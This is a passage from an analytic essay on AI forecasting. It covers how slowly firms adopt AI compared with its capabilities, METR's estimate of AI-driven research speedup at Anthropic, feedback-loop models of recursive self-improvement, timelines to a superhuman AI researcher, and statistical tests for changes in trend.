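| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% |

These figures could all be right, since the executives' survey counts older machine learning as well as chatbots, and graduates of a business programme are unlikely to be typical owners. Only 15% of those graduates say they have fully integrated AI into their core operations. The executives use AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% of them never use it.

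Hours are the closest of these measures to the share of work tasks, and they give by far the lowest number. The Census data also give a low number when adjusted for how much of each firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau lists. If every firm using AI used it in three functions, and all functions were equally large, the employee-weighted figure of 32% would fall to about 6%.

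Breadth and depth can also grow at very different speeds. Allen reports that the Census share rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. Over nearly the same period, the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at work every day rose from 12.1% to 12.6%, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an article from The Economist. The second figure is more useful to an investor estimating how much firms will spend on AI.

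### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that people will adopt AI slowly even if its capabilities improve quickly. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They divide the path from a new method to its effect on society into four stages, which Narayanan lays out in his slides.

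| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details of a working product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and concern for safety |
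| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

The stages also affect each other. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, slow adoption would also slow capability, so the two S-curves would not be independent.

In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mistaking access for adoption. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but adoption depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but, by their account, took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who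 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

They report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. After GPT-5 began deciding automatically when to reason, use rose dramatically. At least part of the earlier low use, which had looked like slow human adaptation, came from people not bothering with the model menu, and one product update fixed that.

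Other obstacles are harder to remove. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements. They expect faster legal work to make disputes more elaborate rather than make justice cheaper.

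Narayanan's slides use radiology as a case study. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't think this is because radiologists outperform AI at any identified skill. But employment doesn't measure adoption, since radiologists could use AI for every scan and still grow in number if hospitals ordered more scans.

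Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, since it doesn't depend on capability hitting a wall. Time horizons and benchmark scores therefore can't test it on their own, but it can be tested by measuring how far use lags behind capability. The Census figures allow a crude version of this test. METR's time horizons rose many times over between early 2024 and mid-2026, while the steepness of the adoption curve stayed at about 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, though a yes-or-no question to firms wouldn't detect heavier use by those already using AI.

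### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The historical case for slow adoption draws heavily on the work of the economic historian Paul David. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), he asked why computers had raised productivity so little and found a precedent in electricity. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half about two decades later, and factory productivity surged only in the 1920s.

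The delay came largely from the way steam had shaped factories. One engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its motion to every machine, so owners built upwards and put machines near the shaft. Many first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained little. Owners gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. They often had to wait to do this until an old factory was due for replacement.

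Britain's gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that the IMF (2025) summarises. One reason was the need for reorganisation. The other was that industries using steam were a small part of the economy at first, so even large improvements in them had little effect on the economy as a whole.

These precedents support expecting a lag between what AI can do and how much it is used, but they don't establish how long it will be. A rise from 5% to 50% in twenty years fits an S-curve with a steepness of about 0.15, less than a third of the 0.5 for AI in American firms. This overstates AI's relative speed, because the older figure measures a share of factory power, while the AI figure counts any use at all. AI could still spread faster, since it needs no new building and most office workers already have the computer it runs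 on. Tractors, which also took farmers decades to adopt, required a large purchase.

The productivity J-curve, proposed by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, explains why measured productivity can fall before it rises when a new general-purpose technology is adopted. The technology needs investment in training, procedures and new ways of working, which national accounts mostly leave out of output. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million and measured productivity drops by 10%, even if the new procedures are worth $1 million. If output later rises to $11.5 million, the statistics show a 15% gain over the original level but omit the investment that contributed to it.

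Poor productivity figures aren't evidence that a boom is coming, because a useless technology would produce them too. In the executives' survey that @IT describes, 89% of firms across four countries reported no effect of AI on productivity over three years. Hidden investment would help distinguish a J-curve from plain failure, but there isn't much sign of it in small firms. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that only about one in ten respondents to a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey had been offered formal AI training. For those firms, shallow use is a more likely explanation than a costly reorganisation that hasn't yet raised productivity.

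### How much change is already on the way

If adoption lags by years, a lot could still change even if AI stopped improving. An opinion article in the Observer (2026) argues that the effects of existing AI would take more than a decade to work through institutions, and that only 10 to 15% of them have arrived so far. It doesn't explain where those numbers come from, but they are at least possible. In the earlier example, if capability stopped rising in year 3, it would stay at 92% while adoption was only at 8%, so about 9% of the eventual use would have happened.

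This view starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads but leads to a more urgent conclusion. It assumes that every unused capability will eventually bring change, but some capabilities may never be worth using in some places. The bakery, for example, is too small to pay for a camera that checks ingredients.

A large stock of unused capability can be worth very little, according to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Erdil (2025) reconstructs the estimate in *What AI can currently do is not the story* in order to criticise it. About 20% of American work, measured by pay, is exposed to language models. Acemoglu assumes that 23% of this is worth automating, the figure that Svanberg and colleagues found for computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of work. If AI cuts costs on that work by 15%, its productivity rises by about 17.6% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.176). Multiplying 4.6%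 by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8% for the whole economy over ten years.

Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a better version of the language models of the time, but he objects that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it can't do yet. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. If Erdil is right, today's gap is mainly useful for forecasting the next few years. Over a decade, growth in capability would matter more, although each new ability would still take time to be adopted.

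Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI at work, is more worried about speed. In *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, published in One Useful Thing in June 2026, he argued that institutions move at the speed of people or committees, so the gap between them and AI will keep widening as long as AI improves exponentially. An organisation that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 was planning for systems that could do a couple of hours of work. A few months later, a single prompt could produce sixteen or more hours of work.

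Whether the gap keeps widening depends on the unit used to measure it. If the length of task AI can do grows tenfold a year, and an organisation's use of AI is always exactly one year behind, then the gap grows from 36 hours to 360 when AI goes from 40-hour tasks to 400-hour tasks, but the lag is still one year. Measured as a share of tasks, the gap would eventually have to close, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

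Mollick's example of the outdated plan also suggests that faster progress could delay adoption. A manager who needs a year to reorganise around today's AI has a good reason to wait if they expect that AI to be obsolete by then.

### Whether agents can remove the obstacles themselves

The strongest argument against expecting slow adoption is that AI might help firms adopt it, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory. A capable enough agent might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, work out which jobs to take on, and explain itself to the staff. The lag between what AI can do and how much it is used would then shrink as capability grew, and firms would eventually adopt AI almost as fast as it improved.

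Some evidence for this comes from inside AI companies. Mollick cites a study by OpenAI and academic economists in which OpenAI's legal and human resources staff adopted agents at nearly the same rate as its technical staff. A quarter of OpenAI's workers run at least four agents at once every week. He also cites a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which software engineers succeeded about as often as people in other professions. Expertise in the subject of the task mattered more than being a programmer. Employees of an AI company have unusually good access to its products and are strongly encouraged to use them, so their experience is better evidence of what is possible than of what other companies, such as insurers, will do.

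Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea because they think the important limits are outside the AI system, where better design can't remove them. The Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey suggests each side is right about some obstacles. Of the small-business workers surveyed, 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and 41% mentioned a lack of skills. An agent could plausibly help with both. But 47% were concerned about privacy or security, and an agent that needs access to the firm's files and accounts could add to that concern. An agent also can't grant itself a licence to practise medicine or accept legal liability for a mistake.

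New firms are the most likely way around the slowest obstacles. A start-up built around AI has no old procedures to change, and it can win customers from an established firm that is still reorganising. An industry could therefore adopt AI quickly even if few of its existing firms did. Start-ups would still need any permission their industry requires to operate, so this should happen sooner in graphic design than in banking.

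The two views predict different lags between when AI can do a task and when people use it for that task. Suppose AI became able to do one task in 2023 and another in 2026, in the same kind of firm and under the same rules. If people took three years to use AI for a tenth of the work on the first task but only one year on the second, that would support the claim that agents speed up their own adoption. Lags of about three years for both would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Testing this requires repeated surveys of the hours spent on particular tasks. Counting the firms that have used AI in the past two weeks would not be enough.

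## Estimating when AI overtakes people in AI research

When AI overtakes people at AI research, AI may start improving faster, because the research produces better AI. Overtaking people at chess or translation doesn't have this effect. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index and need another 30 points to match the best human experts, so the crossover is two years away. If AI takes over enough of the research after one year to double the pace, models gain the last 15 points in six months, and the crossover comes six months earlier than a straight-line forecast would put it. AI research is therefore the strongest candidate for a crossover that is also a turning point.

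The date to forecast is when AI systems reach research parity, meaning they contribute as much research work as all the human researchers in a field or company combined.

### Why research effort could speed up abruptly

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure AI's research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. AI reaches parity when adding it is equivalent to doubling the number of human researchers. They estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by at most 4% a year, while AI's grows at least 25-fold a year. Each year, more efficient models let the same computers run about ten times as many copies, and the computing power for running them grows about 2.5-fold.

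Total effort therefore grows about as slowly as human effort until AI effort reaches a similar size, and then grows at about the same rate as AI effort. The table starts with human effort at 1 and AI effort at 0.01, which is an invented figure.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 28% |
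| 2 | 1.08 | 6.25 | 7.33 | 5.7-fold |
| 3 | 1.12 | 156 | 157 | 21-fold |

Human effort and AI effort each grow at a constant rate, yet growth in total effort rises from 5% a year to 21-fold a year. AI effort matches human effort after about 17 months. If AI effort had started at 0.001, it would have matched human effort only nine months later, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about how much research AI does today and still get the date roughly right.

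The change would be less abrupt inside an AI company, where human effort also grows quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. If human effort grows 2.5-fold a year, parity in the example takes two years, and total effort is already more than doubling every year before AI makes a significant contribution.

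Doubling research effort also less than doubles the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 100 times the effort in a year makes research only about 30 times as fast, which means speed rises with effort to the power of 0.75. On this assumption, reaching parity would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68). Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so sustaining the same speed takes more and more effort.

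MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that AI could produce more than three centuries' worth of technological progress in the decade after parity, even if AI effort grows only fivefold a year. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold back some fields, but they expect enough progress in fields that depend on thinking and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. AI research only partly fits that description, because even an AI with many good ideas would need computing power to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

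### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how close a company is to parity comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff.

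METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold change in slope on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the slope changed in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. The size of the change depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because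 it includes newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doesn't think these explain why it has lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If the twofold speedup is divided on a logarithmic scale, AI's share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

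That is the speedup the earlier calculation gave for research parity, so by MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, AI may already contribute about as much to Anthropic's research as its human researchers do. I treat this as only a rough indication, because the exponent of 0.75 describes research in general. If speed rose in proportion to effort, AI would be contributing about 70% as much as people. If extra effort added less speed than the exponent implies, AI would already be past parity.

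This kind of parity doesn't require AI to do whole projects. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks when working alone. Anthropic reported in September that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. If Claude did that quarter instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. At least half of the 1.7-fold speedup would have to come from Claude helping people with the rest of the work. This fits what METR heard from Anthropic, that research was speeding up mainly through AI assistance.

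Measures of individual productivity are much higher. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and said Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation.

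### Doubts about the twofold figure

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

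Toby Ord makes the strongest criticism of the public evidence. He points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over a single year, a jump worth six months of earlier progress would account for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. If AI caused 80% of Ord's smaller speedup, the earlier calculation would put its contribution at a little over 40% of what people contribute, well short of parity.

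The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That is a reasonable answer for readers who trust METR's judgement, but others can't check the evidence. METR also varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models, and almost every version still gave roughly a doubling. These variations show that the slope of the scores changed, but not whether a larger model or faster research changed it.

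Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its faster pace might not last after it caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to try to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

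METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. It adds that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that models do worse at some kinds of judgement that research depends on, such as designing a useful evaluation. Tests can also miss progress. METR notes that growth in mathematics scores has hardly sped up even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

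### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

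The second test concerns the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, so making staff work 12 times as fast would not be enough by itself to meet it. AI also doesn't have to cause the whole doubling. A twofold speedup with 80% due to AI would meet that part of the test, even though AI's share amounts to a speedup of only about 1.7 times.

The size of a measured speedup depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it sustained without such help. If that fastest pace was 1.3 times its earlier average, then a current pace of twice the average would be only about 1.5 times the fastest earlier pace.

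In its August risk report, Anthropic said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic then changed its position in the documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, since the later one was about the direction of Anthropic's research rather than a single model. Ajeya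 Cotra, writing about her METR colleagues' report, also thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

Counting expected progress makes sense for a safety rule, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But it makes the date much less useful to forecasters, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much faster it expects them to make progress, or when. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* adds that there is no evidence so far that Anthropic has built a system that can improve itself without people.

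### When each gain produces a larger one

Research could become twice as fast without continuing to accelerate. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each gain in AI capability has to yield enough additional research to produce a larger gain next time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the Xerox 914 photocopier, released in 1959, as an example of a feedback loop that was far too weak. It saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's own engineers design the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that AI's feedback loop is strong enough at roughly even.

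Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that researchers can estimate. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. It occurs when

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. "Efficiency" means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power.

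The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple each year, which makes the return 1. So once efficiency has doubled and the easier improvements are gone, a company needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. They also estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's capability index by about 4.5 points.

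Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much those 4.5 points increase research effort. If research effort grows exponentially at rate r per point, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by e^(4.5r).

| Increase in research effort per index point | Effort after efficiency doubles | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times | Slows |
| 15% | 2 times | Stays about the same |
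| 20% | 2.5 times | Speeds up |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on what engineers say about how much AI helps them. That is below the 15% the loop needs, so they conclude that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

The conclusion is fragile, because the 15% bar depends on inputs that nobody outside the companies can measure well. In one of the cited estimates, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make the return to research 2.1 and lower the bar to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the bar rises to about 23%. Such fast growth is possible, since OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

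Crossing the bar might also produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation, each costing 1 unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that kind ten times as efficient reduces the total cost from 2 to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain, and further improvements to it can't raise the gain above 2. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI could keep getting better at speeding up training code without improving as quickly at most other work. AI research would then accelerate, but AI's progress toward overtaking lawyers, for example, would change little.

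Revenue can strengthen the loop, because better AI earns more money that the company can spend on computers and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this effect to be slower than the research loop, and it doesn't meet their strict test, which holds outside inputs fixed. But customers wouldn't notice the difference, because models would improve faster in either case.

### How METR's report changes the picture

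Tom Davidson, whose earlier models of AI takeoff influenced this literature, divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

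Davidson changed his mind most about how much research labour better AI provides. A moderate gain on the index led to a large increase in useful labour, so he now considers that stage much stronger than before.

He changed his mind less about whether more labour can increase total effort without more computers for experiments. Anthropic's computing power has not been growing faster than before. If research needed labour and computing in fixed proportions, additional AI labour would have made almost no difference. The near-doubling of the pace therefore rules out fixed proportions, but progress could still reach a limit at a slightly faster pace. Suppose AI makes 45% of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. By the general bottleneck formula, progress is then 1.7 times as fast, in line with both the staff polls and METR's estimate. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't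 raise that above 1.8 times unless it took on more of the process.

METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, the part of the report that would help most in choosing between a ceiling of 1.8 and continued acceleration.

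The last stage is the link from research effort to better AI. Davidson argues that if AI was not the main cause of the recent speedup, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than he expected, perhaps because reinforcement learning made progress easier. That would strengthen the link. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of at least one stage.

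He still thinks the loop "could go either way". Even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a "superhuman AI researcher" as its milestone, which AI reaches roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

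Doing AI research without any people is a much harder milestone for AI to reach than parity in total contribution. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a company's research, but people have to choose which projects to pursue. AI contributes far more than people do, yet the company might make little progress without them. METR's evidence bears on how much AI contributes, not on whether it can do the research alone.

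Lifland and colleagues give several extrapolations to that point.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
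| Davidson's simple model, if the feedback loop sustains itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Including uncertainty about the model's settings changes the earlier date in the first row by only two months. In the fourth row, December is the estimate if the staff's reports are accurate, and July is the estimate if AI contributed almost nothing a year ago and all the speedup has happened since.

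Each of the forecasters now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be, because most of the dates rely on METR's estimate or on information from Anthropic. If Ord is right that the true speedup is 1.4, several dates would move later together. Three of the simple extrapolations also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates would be too late if that acceleration is large. The date based on staff reports could be too early if staff overestimate how much AI helps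 them.

The earliest date, in February, may be unreliable because it comes from keeping the rare runs that happened to match the new estimate. Before METR's report, even the group's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues examined whether they had chosen the wrong settings or built the wrong kind of model, but reached no strong conclusion. Keeping the matching runs is a sensible correction if the settings were wrong, but if the model itself was wrong, those runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict later progress poorly.

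The result also depends on how quickly the speedup grew. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the forecast date gets later, because many of the runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

New measurements could help to test these forecasts well before the end of 2027. If the speedup rose by another 0.5 every six months, it would be about 2.2 in May 2027, whereas in the bottleneck example it could not exceed 1.8. METR's current range, from 1.3 to 3, includes both numbers, so a forecaster could not tell them apart with another estimate of the same precision. That would take either more exact measurements or evidence about which parts of the research are still held up waiting for people or computers.

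## Testing whether there is a single turning point

The speedup at Anthropic appears as a change in the slope of a trend around October 2025. Statisticians call the date when a slope changes a change point. Anyone who claims that a trend has turned should be able to find a change point in the data. But a change point isn't enough to establish a turning point, because a slope can rise for a few months and then fall back, or rise on a measure that has little effect on people's lives.

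### Fitting one line, then two

The usual test compares a straight line with a line that bends at a date τ:

score = a + bt

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before τ and adds c points a year after it. The bent line can't fit worse than the straight one, because the two are identical when c is zero. It will usually fit a little better even if nothing changed, since it can bend to follow noise. The test therefore adds a penalty for each extra parameter. Two common versions are

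AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line. A lower value is better for both.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this test to the 17 models that set a new record on its capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the fit with the smallest error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year until that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards.

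| | Straight line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The bent line scores better on both AIC and BIC. It also did so about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC when the researchers repeated the test on random resamples of the records. The date of the bend is much less certain than the speedup. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

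Working backward from the AIC and BIC scores, we find that the bend reduces the squared error by about 42%, but the straight line already explained about 94% of the variation. The test also counts the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, although trying thousands of dates gives the bent line more chances to fit noise. If we counted the date as three parameters, the bent line would still score slightly better than the straight line on AIC (47.6 to 48.8, where lower is better) but worse on BIC (52.7 to 50.4).

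Only six of the 17 records come before the bend, and four of those date from about three months in the winter of 2021–22. The record then rose by 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The slope before the bend therefore depends on a few old models, whose scores are uncertain, and one slow year. Epoch AI says that excluding models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

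### Other descriptions of the same speedup

A bend is only one way to describe progress that gets faster. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months, then repeated this with more data. Two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

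Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, and most of the accelerating candidates speed up smoothly, without a bend. If one of those smooth curves is right, there is no single date when progress sped up. On a fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a single straight line did best. That measure included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speedup.

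The dates don't quite agree either. Epoch AI's first analysis found a similar bend in METR's time horizons in October 2024, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* cites a fit that puts it in February or March of that year. The bend is usually attributed to reasoning models, but OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, about half a year after the earlier date. Several models without built-in reasoning are also already on the faster trend.

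Epoch AI now starts the faster trend on its index with the first reasoning models. It estimates that the highest score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. September is about three weeks after the end of the interval its earlier test gave for the change in trend. That may be because the earlier test required the two trend lines to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in scores, the fitted line would have to steepen before the jump to reach the later scores.

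### How long a real change takes to show

Suppose a new record arrives every two months, and each score is off by about 2 points in a random direction. The old trend was exactly 15 points a year, and the forecaster knows the date on which it may have changed. She estimates the new slope only from records set after that date. Its standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is

noise / √(sum of squared distances between the release dates and their average)

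Four records arrive 2, 4, 6 and 8 months after the change, which is 3, 1, 1 and 3 months from their average date. The squares of these distances, measured in years, add up to 0.139, so the standard error is 2/√0.139, or 5.4 points a year.

| Records since the change | Standard error, points a year | Rise from 15 to 30, in standard errors | Rise from 15 to 20, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
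| 3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 3.2 |

By the common standard of two standard errors, a doubling of the pace can be detected after four records, or eight months, and a rise of a third after seven records, or fourteen months. These figures are averages, and with seven records the smaller change would meet the standard only about 58% of the time.

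During the eight months it takes to detect a doubling, the index would rise by 20 points instead of 10. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so AI could improve a great deal before anyone could show that the trend had changed.

Detection is harder than this with real data. If the forecaster had only ten earlier records to estimate the old slope from, she would need eight new ones to detect the smaller change. She would need still more if she chose the date after seeing the data. If she tried ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she would have a 40% chance of finding at least one bend where there was none. To bring that chance back to 5%, she would have to require a change of about 2.8 standard errors at each date. Detecting the doubling would then take four or five records, and detecting the smaller change would take nine. Neighbouring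 dates share most of their data, so they need a smaller correction than ten unrelated dates would, but they still need one.

### Bends that come from the scale

Suppose the best score in six successive years is 100, 110, 120, 135, 150 and 165. The pace rises from 10 to 15 points a year once the score reaches 120. If a test designer decides that each point below 120 represents one and a half times as much progress as a point above it, and rescales the scores to match, they become 90, 105, 120, 135, 150 and 165. Every model keeps its rank, but the best score now rises by 15 points every year, so the turning point disappears.

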